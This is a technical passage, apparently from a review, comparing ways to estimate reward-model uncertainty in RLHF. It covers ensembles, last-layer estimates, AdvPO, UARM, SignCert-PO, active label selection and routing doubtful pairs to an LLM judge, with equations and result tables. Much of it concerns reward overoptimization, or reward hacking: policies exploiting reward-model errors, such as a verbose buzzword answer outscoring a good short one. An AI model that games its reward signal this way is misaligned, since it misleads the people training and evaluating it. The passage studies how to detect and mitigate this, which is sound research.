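In best-of-n sampling, most of the gain came from averaging, and the variance penalty added at most 3.6 points. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a penalty slightly reduced win rates in best-of-n sampling, which is another reason to expect little from it there. In PPO, the variance penalty improved on the mean by 2.8 to 8.2 points. PPO can move the policy much further from the training data, giving the policy more opportunity to exploit errors on which the models disagree. The minimum did almost as well as the variance penalty in PPO and has no coefficient to tune.

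Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no noticeable loss of performance, even when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a KL weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which reduced performance considerably.

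During PPO with noisy labels, the ensemble's variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean reward, but only by about 20 percent with a variance penalty. The penalty therefore kept the policy among responses on which the reward models agreed. This helps when agreement indicates accuracy, but not when all the models share a flaw.

The experiments compared five reward models with one of the same size, not with a larger model that needs as much memory as all five. But the improvement persisted at all three model sizes, so Coste and colleagues argue that ensembles and larger models are complementary.

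### AdvPO searches for one worst reward head

Penalizing each response separately assumes a separate worst case for each one. But a reward model has only one head, so an error in one of its weights affects many responses at once. If a weight is too high, the model overrates responses with a large positive value in that coordinate and underrates those with a large negative value. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO) accounts for this by searching for the single head that would be worst for the policy as a whole.

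The search covers a confidence region around the trained weights ŵ, made up of all heads w for which

√( (w − ŵ)ᵀ M (w − ŵ) ) ≤ b

M is the coverage matrix from the last-layer formula. The region is narrow in directions with many training embeddings and wide in directions with few. AdvPO then works as follows:

1. Compute the average embedding of the policy's current responses and subtract the average embedding of a set of reference responses. Call the difference g.
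2. Find the head in the region that makes the policy's average lead over the references as small as possible.
3. Score the policy's responses with that head, apply the usual KL penalty and update the policy.
4. Repeat, because the change in the policy also changes g and the worst head.

Step 2 does not require a numerical search. The worst head is

w = ŵ − b M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

and the policy's average lead with that head is

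ŵ · g − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The second term is the last-layer uncertainty U, applied to the average difference g instead of a single embedding.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, b is 1 and the head weights are (0.5, 0.8). Suppose the policy's average embedding exceeds that of the references by g = (0, 1). Then √(gᵀM⁻¹g) is 0.5 and the worst head is (0.5, 0.3), so the policy's apparent lead falls from 0.8 to 0.3. If g were (1, 0), the lead would fall only from 0.5 to 0.4, because the training data determine the first weight much more precisely.

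The reference responses can be any acceptable answers, such as ones that annotators preferred or that came from the starting policy. Comparing the policy with them removes anything that all responses have in common. Without references, g would be the policy's average embedding, and the worst head might lower the rewards of all responses together, which wouldn't show whether the policy has improved.

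Zhang and colleagues give a different justification. They show that using references adds a term to the objective that pulls the policy towards them, and that this guards against excessive pessimism if the references have a positive true reward on average. However, a reward learned from comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so "positive" has no fixed meaning. This makes the condition harder to defend than the comparison with a reference.

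AdvPO also has the problem with M described earlier. It hardly penalizes a policy for drifting along a coordinate that was large in every training response but never differed between the two responses in a pair.

### Errors that cancel in the average

AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately, because errors can cancel across responses. Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often, and their embeddings differ from those of the references by (0, 2) and (0, −2). Each response has an uncertainty of √(4/4) = 1, so penalizing them separately gives an average penalty of 1. AdvPO averages the two differences first, which gives zero, so its penalty is zero. If the second weight is 0.5 too high, the model overrates the first response by 1 and underrates the second by 1, so the average reward is still correct.

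The cancellation can be partial. If the policy produces the first response three times as often as the second, g is (0, 1) and the AdvPO penalty is 0.5, while the per-response penalty still averages 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO subtracts no more than a per-response penalty does when both use the same references and b, because the length of an average vector is never greater than the average of the vectors' lengths. The proof does not show that subtracting less leads to a better policy.

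A correct average can hide errors that matter to users. Suppose the (0, 2) responses all answer legal questions and the (0, −2) responses all answer casual ones. The reward model then overrates every legal answer by 1, and AdvPO's bound on the average does not reveal this error. A penalty for each response would at least mark both kinds of answer as uncertain.

The cancellation can also hide uncertainty about which of two responses is better. If both answer the same prompt, which one scores higher depends on the poorly determined second weight. While the policy produces them equally often, AdvPO makes no adjustment, and the policy moves towards the one with the higher score. This makes g nonzero, and AdvPO then applies the full adjustment, because the worst head depends only on the direction of g. For example, g = (0, 0.01) lowers the second weight to 0.3, just as g = (0, 1) does, while g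 = (0, −0.01) would raise it to 1.3. Random variation in the sampled responses could therefore reverse the adjustment when the differences nearly cancel.

### Policies trained with the last-layer estimate

Zhang and colleagues trained policies without a KL penalty in a simulated setup and tracked the gold reward. The gold reward eventually fell with ordinary PPO but stayed high with AdvPO, and the uncertainty of AdvPO's responses remained stable.

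They then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models and policies on real human preferences, with a KL weight of 0.05. To compare two policies, they had GPT-4 judge each pair of responses in both orders. If its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people judged the pair and the majority decided. The comparisons used 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR.

The next table gives the first policy's wins and losses, leaving out ties. The last two columns divide the margin (wins minus losses) by the standard error it would have if the two policies were equally good. That standard error is √((wins + losses)/n), where wins and losses are shares of the n prompts. Two equally good policies would show a margin of more than two standard errors about 5 percent of the time.

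| First policy | Second policy | HH, wins–losses | TL;DR, wins–losses | HH, standard errors | TL;DR, standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty | PPO without uncertainty | 33.5–27.0% | 50–30% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Last-layer penalty | Penalty from three 3B models | 39.5–31.0% | 64–26% | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| AdvPO | Last-layer penalty | 36.0–24.5% | 67–30% | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| AdvPO | PPO without uncertainty | 31.0–20.0% | 75–18% | 2.2 | 5.9 |
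| AdvPO | PPO with references | 35.5–25.0% | 55–39% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| AdvPO | AdvPO without references | 36.5–30.5% | 74–17% | 1.0 | 6.0 |

The second row compares the two families most cleanly, because both policies received a penalty for each response. The last-layer estimate did better on both datasets, and the difference is too large to be chance on TL;DR but not on HH. The reported shares for TL;DR add up to only 98 percent, but the missing 2 percent could not change the conclusion.

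The comparison still does not isolate the effect of the estimator. The last-layer policy trained on rewards from one 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, while the ensemble policy trained on the mean of three 3-billion-parameter models from OpenLLaMA, a separately trained family. The larger model may have given better rewards. This is especially likely on TL;DR, where the small ensemble's uncertainty had also not tracked the gap between proxy and gold rewards. Zhang and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a three-member 7-billion-parameter ensemble in that earlier test, but they did not train a policy with it. They also did not train a policy on the small ensemble's mean without a penalty, which would have shown whether penalizing its variance helped or hurt.

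AdvPO's larger margins are even weaker evidence about the estimator. When it beat the last-layer penalty, both policies used the same uncertainty estimate, so the difference came from the adversarial objective, the references or both. The fifth row suggests that the references mattered a great deal on TL;DR. AdvPO led ordinary PPO by 57 points, but its lead was only 16 points when PPO also subtracted the references' rewards. The references were the responses annotators had preferred, which Zhang and colleagues note were of high quality on TL;DR and mixed quality on HH.

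AdvPO may also have benefited from how Zhang and colleagues chose each policy's final checkpoint. For PPO, they took the one with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which can favour an overoptimized policy. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not been rising continuously. Some of AdvPO's advantage could therefore come from a better stopping rule. The standard errors do not account for any of this or for variation between training runs.

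### Uncertainty when rewards are relative to a group

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes a response more likely, or less likely if the advantage is negative. Subtracting the mean removes any uncertainty penalty that is the same for every response in the group.

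Pan and colleagues give an example of how one unreliable score can distort a group of responses. A prompt asks for a brief tip. A good short answer gets a reward of 8, while a long, repetitive answer full of buzzwords gets 20. The four responses have a mean reward of 9, so training would discourage the good answer, whose advantage is −0.15, and strongly reinforce the bad one, whose advantage is 1.66.

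Their method, UARM, multiplies each advantage by a reliability weight:

weight = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of the response)

It computes the noise variance from the width of each response's prediction interval. The signal variance is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance, and its square root replaces the group's standard deviation in the advantage. In the example, the rewards have a variance of about 44. If the noise variance is 100 for the bad answer and 1 for each of the others, the signal variance is about 18, and the bad answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40.

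The good answer's advantage, however, falls from −0.15 to −0.22. UARM still subtracts the ordinary mean, which the unreliable score has raised to 9. Subtracting one noise standard deviation from each reward before computing the mean would avoid this. The good answer's reward would become 7, the bad answer's 10, and the mean 5.75, so the good answer would be above average, though still behind the bad one. Pan and colleagues claim better policies in their abstract, but their experiments cover only reward prediction, and they leave a broader evaluation of policy training to future work.

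Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) did train policies this way in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They compared their own method, SignCert-PO, with AdvPO and an ensemble variance penalty, using a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the final policy's response to one written by a person. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smallest policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the others.

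| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| No uncertainty | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
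| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble penalty did worse than no penalty in all four summarization settings and better in both AlpacaFarm settings, which test general instruction following. AdvPO beat the ensemble in four of the six settings, but with Qwen 1.5B on TL;DR, training without an uncertainty estimate beat both. These results support AdvPO over this kind of ensemble, but they don't show that penalizing uncertain rewards reliably helps.

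The ensemble consisted of three smaller reward models, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Ono and colleagues report that larger members did not improve the ensemble's result with Pythia 1B on TL;DR, which is evidence that size does not fully explain the result there. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single training run, as do two of AdvPO's. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, which a developer without a gold model could not do. They designed SignCert-PO, so they had a stake in how it performed, but not in whether AdvPO beat the ensemble.

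With AdvPO, each training step took 45 percent longer than training without uncertainty for Pythia 1B and 53 percent longer for Qwen 1.5B. This slowdown is larger than the computation for the last-layer formula alone would suggest, and Ono and colleagues attribute it to AdvPO's modified optimization procedure.

SignCert-PO also considers errors in a linear head, but it does so separately for each response. Let z be the difference between a response's embedding and the average embedding of its group, so that the advantage is A = w · z. If the head's weights can move by a distance of up to ε, the worst-case size of the advantage is

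|A| − ε‖z‖

where ‖z‖ is the ordinary length of z. The method keeps the sign of A when this number is positive and reverses it when the number is negative. Unlike pessimism, which always lowers uncertain rewards, it moves uncertain advantages towards zero from either side, and past zero if they are uncertain enough. In one set of experiments, the settings reversed the advantage for 40 percent of the responses.

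With Pythia 1B on TL;DR, the gold reward at the end of SignCert-PO training was higher than the best value that training without uncertainty reached at any point, so early stopping alone doesn't explain the gain. SignCert-PO still needed a large enough KL penalty. With a KL weight of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

SignCert-PO beat AdvPO in all six settings, although the margins were only 1.2 and 2.2 points with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policies. Its uncertainty term, ‖z‖, contains no information about the training data. It equals the last-layer formula's result when the coverage matrix is the identity, meaning that every direction is equally well covered. In the two-dimensional example, ‖z‖ assigns the same uncertainty to (2, 0) and (0, 2), whereas the formula with M gives 0.2 and 1.0. SignCert-PO also has a different objective from AdvPO, so the comparison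 does not show that coverage is useless. However, a method that ignores coverage can still improve a policy this much, so a better policy is not in itself evidence that an uncertainty estimate reflects where the training data are sparse.

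## Which estimate is better for choosing what to label or when to consult a stronger judge?

Developers can also use uncertainty to choose the comparisons that would teach the reward model most if people labelled them, or to send doubtful comparisons to a slower but more accurate judge. Choosing by uncertainty often beats choosing at random, but the main studies each test only one family of estimates. The last-layer formula has a practical advantage in labelling because it can account for a new comparison before anyone labels it.

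### Why this differs from a penalty

Choosing which 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons to label requires only ranking them by uncertainty, so doubling every estimate would not change the selection, whereas a penalty needs estimates on the right scale. An estimate that is too high also does less harm in labelling, where it wastes one label, than in a penalty, where it can keep the policy away from a good response throughout training.

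People label pairs, so the estimate should describe the difference between two rewards. With an ensemble, the developer can compute each member's reward difference and take the variance of those differences. With a Bayesian linear head, the score for a pair is

u(x, y₁, y₂) = √( (e₁ − e₂)ᵀ H⁻¹ (e₁ − e₂) )

where e₁ and e₂ are the two embeddings and H is the matrix of embedding differences. Anything the two responses share cancels out. In the earlier example where every training pair had embeddings (3, 1) and (3, 0), u is only 0.1, so another label for that pair would teach the model very little.

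### Updating the matrix one comparison at a time

Let z = e₁ − e₂ be the difference for a newly chosen pair, and let c = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference probability. The new comparison adds c zzᵀ to H. The Sherman-Morrison formula then gives the new inverse without inverting the matrix again:

new H⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − c (H⁻¹z)(H⁻¹z)ᵀ / (1 + c u²)

For 4,096-dimensional embeddings, this takes about 6.7 × 10⁷ operations, roughly 1/200,000 of the number needed to score one 1,000-token response with a 7-billion-parameter model. The embeddings stay the same, so the backbone does not run again. Improving the head's scores still requires the label.

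The update lowers the pair's own variance from u² to u² / (1 + c u²). If u is 2 and p is 0.5, the uncertainty falls to 1.41. If p is 0.99, it falls only to 1.96, because the label will probably confirm what the model already predicts. A high u does not guarantee an informative label. The shortcut described earlier, setting c to 1, ignores this difference.

Each update also multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + c u². When c is constant, the pair with the highest u therefore increases the determinant most. Choosing that pair each time is a greedy form of D-optimal design, a classical method that aims to make the determinant large. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that several recent papers adapt D-optimal design to collecting preferences.

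With c fixed at 1, the update uses no labels, so a developer can apply it after choosing each pair for a batch. Suppose H has 5 and 4 on its diagonal, and the pool contains many pairs with a difference of (1, 0) and many with (0, 1). Their uncertainties are 0.45 and 0.50. If the developer chooses the ten most uncertain pairs without updating, all ten have a difference of (0, 1), and the uncertainty for (1, 0) stays at 0.45. Updating after each choice splits the batch almost evenly and lowers both uncertainties to 0.33 or less. An ensemble's disagreement normally changes only after its members have trained on the new labels.

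### Choosing labels with the last layer

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use the pairwise score to choose both the prompt and the two responses. They prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their construction, the two responses' embeddings differ by (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where they differ by (−0.5, 0.87). With 10,000 prompts and 100 random labels, there is at least a 98 percent chance that both the sample misses the unusual prompt and every label favours the better response. The learned weights then rank the unusual prompt's two responses in the wrong order. The pairwise score would select that prompt by the second label.

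The proof concerns the worst prompt. With these numbers, the mistake lowers reward by 9.2 points on one prompt but by less than 0.001 points on average. Das and colleagues also prove a bound on their method's worst-case loss that shrinks as labels are added, assuming fixed embeddings and an exactly linear reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is proportional to d/√T for d embedding dimensions and T labels, so with 4,096 dimensions it guarantees little before about 17 million labels.

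Their experiments use a simpler version that leaves out the p(1 − p) factors and updates the matrix only after each batch. In a test with GPT-2 and film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. A reward model trained on 5 percent of the 5,000 comparisons, selected by uncertainty, was more accurate than one trained on 40 percent selected at random. Positive sentiment is a much simpler preference than helpfulness, which may be why so few labels were enough.

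They also trained Gemma 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward. With 2,000 comparisons each, the policy based on labels chosen by uncertainty beat the one based on randomly chosen labels about 60 percent of the time. But they had built the pool so that over half of its pairs were close calls, which they expected to hurt random selection, so the advantage could be smaller in an ordinary pool.

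*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) proposes applying the Laplace approximation to the last layer of a trained reward model and using the resulting uncertainty to choose which comparisons people should label. The method is designed for existing training pipelines and requires no change to the reward model's architecture or training.

### Choosing labels with ensembles

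The rule that turns uncertainty into a choice can matter as much as the estimate. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, trained ten small networks on frozen embeddings from Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the researchers compared four ways of choosing two of them for a simulated rater:

- passive sampling, which picks two responses at random
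- Boltzmann exploration, which favours responses with high rewards from a single network
- infomax, which picks the pair whose preference probability varies most across the ten networks
- double Thompson sampling, which draws two of the ten networks at random and takes each one's favourite response, redrawing if they agree.

Double Thompson sampling did best. Passive sampling needed 30,000 comparisons to reach a level of performance that double Thompson sampling matched with about a tenth as many. Infomax used the same kind of ensemble and learned quickly at first, but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept using labels on responses that were uncertain but already looked poor. Double Thompson sampling focuses on responses that could plausibly be the best, which are the ones best-of-n sampling will have to rank.

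Boltzmann exploration also concentrates on promising responses, so its weaker results suggest that uncertainty itself contributed. More accurate rewards are a less likely explanation, because the ensemble and the single network predicted individual labels about equally well after 40,000 comparisons. The ensemble was much better at predicting several labels jointly, which matters because joint predictions capture how much learning one label helps predict another. Suppose one network gives both of two comparisons a 0.9 probability and another gives both 0.1. The average is 0.5 for each comparison, but there is an 82 percent chance that both labels come out the same way, so learning one helps predict the other. If both networks always predicted 0.5, the averages would be the same, but learning one label would not help predict the other.

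The rater in these experiments was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. Human labels give a less favourable picture. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, selected from about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model. They measured disagreement as

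entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

This measure of disagreement is 0.37 if two networks predict 0.9 and 0.1, and zero if both predict 0.5. Selecting the comparisons with the most disagreement was no better than selecting at random, even with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Gleave and Irving had found the same with fully fine-tuned ensembles, so the frozen backbone probably doesn't fully explain the result.

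Melo and colleagues attribute the failure partly to redundant batches. When they selected prompts by disagreement alone, only about 70 percent of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term that favours prompts in sparse regions of the embedding space, especially regions with few prompts already chosen. This term is updated after every choice within a batch, while the disagreement stays fixed until the networks are retrained. With this term, almost every batch contained only distinct prompts.

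BAL-PM needed 33 percent fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit summaries and 68 percent fewer on summaries of news articles, which the reward model had not seen in training. Disagreement alone also beat random selection on the news articles, so it may be more useful when test prompts differ from the training pool. Melo and colleagues measured these savings by how well the reward model predicted human choices, and did not train policies.

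The second term measures how spread out the prompts are, not how uncertain a reward difference is. It also depends on the quality of the embeddings. Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts could score highly if their embeddings are widely scattered. The last-layer formula has a similar weakness, because unusual embeddings can increase u even when a comparison has little practical value.

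### Sending uncertain comparisons to a judge

Consulting a judge, unlike collecting a label, is meant to correct one decision immediately, so the estimate should pick out pairs on which the judge is more likely to be right than the reward model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this with DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving its verdict.

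Their reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, reads both responses together and predicts the reward difference directly. They trained it on 6,766 human comparisons, presenting each in both orders. To estimate uncertainty, they used SNGP, the distance-preserving method described earlier, which turns the pair's embedding into 4,096 cosine features φ and computes

u = √(1 + 10 φᵀΣφ)

Here Σ is the inverse of a coverage matrix built from the training pairs, as in the Bayesian linear head. The reward model decides the comparison if u is below a threshold, and DeepSeek-R1 decides it otherwise. Xu and colleagues applied spectral normalization only in the last block of the network, so the earlier layers can still merge different inputs.

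The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark whose pairs test for bias towards a response's style. Random routing sends the same number of pairs to the judge.

| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench, by uncertainty | RewardBench, random | Pairs sent to the judge | RM-Bench, by uncertainty | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
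| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5 percent of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 86 percent of the improvement available from sending them all. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1 percent achieved 69 percent of the improvement. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, the reward model and DeepSeek-R1 together were more accurate than either alone, at 98.3 percent compared with 95.8 percent for the reward model and 95.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

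Routing by uncertainty takes longer than random routing for the same number of calls, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. At the largest budget on RM-Bench, evaluation took 3,007 seconds with uncertainty routing and 2,615 with random routing. If random routing were also given 3,007 seconds, interpolation between the reported runs puts its accuracy at about 78.5 percent, which would reduce uncertainty routing's lead from 4.8 points to 3.4.

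Xu and colleagues did not compare their estimate with the simplest alternative, which is to send the judge the pairs whose predicted rewards are closest. They argue that such pairs often reflect divided preferences, which a judge cannot resolve. But every benchmark pair has a designated correct answer, so a small reward difference may well indicate a likely mistake by the reward model. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much the coverage matrix adds beyond reward differences alone.

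They also used routing while training a policy. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses, which made six pairs, and the judge's verdict on a pair counted as a reward difference of 2, 0 or −2. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate against an older GPT-4 model was 28.1 percent with no judge, 29.8 percent when the judge decided the most uncertain 18 percent of pairs, and 28.5 percent when it decided a similar number of randomly chosen pairs. Uncertainty routing beat random routing at all three thresholds tested, but each win rate has a margin of error of about 2 points. On MT-Bench, random routing scored slightly higher at the smallest budget. They did not add the judge's verdicts to the reward model's training data, so similar responses could require another call later.

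Xu and colleagues chose a pairwise reward model because comparisons don't determine the level of a single response's reward, which they say makes that reward's uncertainty ill-defined. This doesn't rule out ordinary reward models for routing, because the score √(zᵀH⁻¹z) and the variance of an ensemble's reward differences both concern two responses to the same prompt, so any offset specific to the prompt cancels.

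### Direct comparisons of the two families

None of these experiments shows whether last-layer estimates or ensembles are better for making these choices. Das and colleagues compare a last-layer estimate only with random selection, and Xu and colleagues compare a related estimate only with random routing. Dwaracherla and colleagues compare an ensemble with methods that ignore uncertainty, while Melo and colleagues compare ensemble-based selection with and without additional terms. *RewardUQ* tests both kinds of estimate, but on fixed response pairs, without using either to select labels. It notes that most earlier studies adopted a single method without evaluating alternatives.

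The robotics experiment described earlier is the closest to a direct test. It favoured the ensemble, but the two methods also used different selection rules, and the gap between infomax and double Thompson sampling shows how much the rule can matter. Researchers could use double Thompson sampling with both estimates to remove this confound. For the last-layer estimate, they would draw two weight vectors from a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with covariance H⁻¹, and select the response that scores highest under each.
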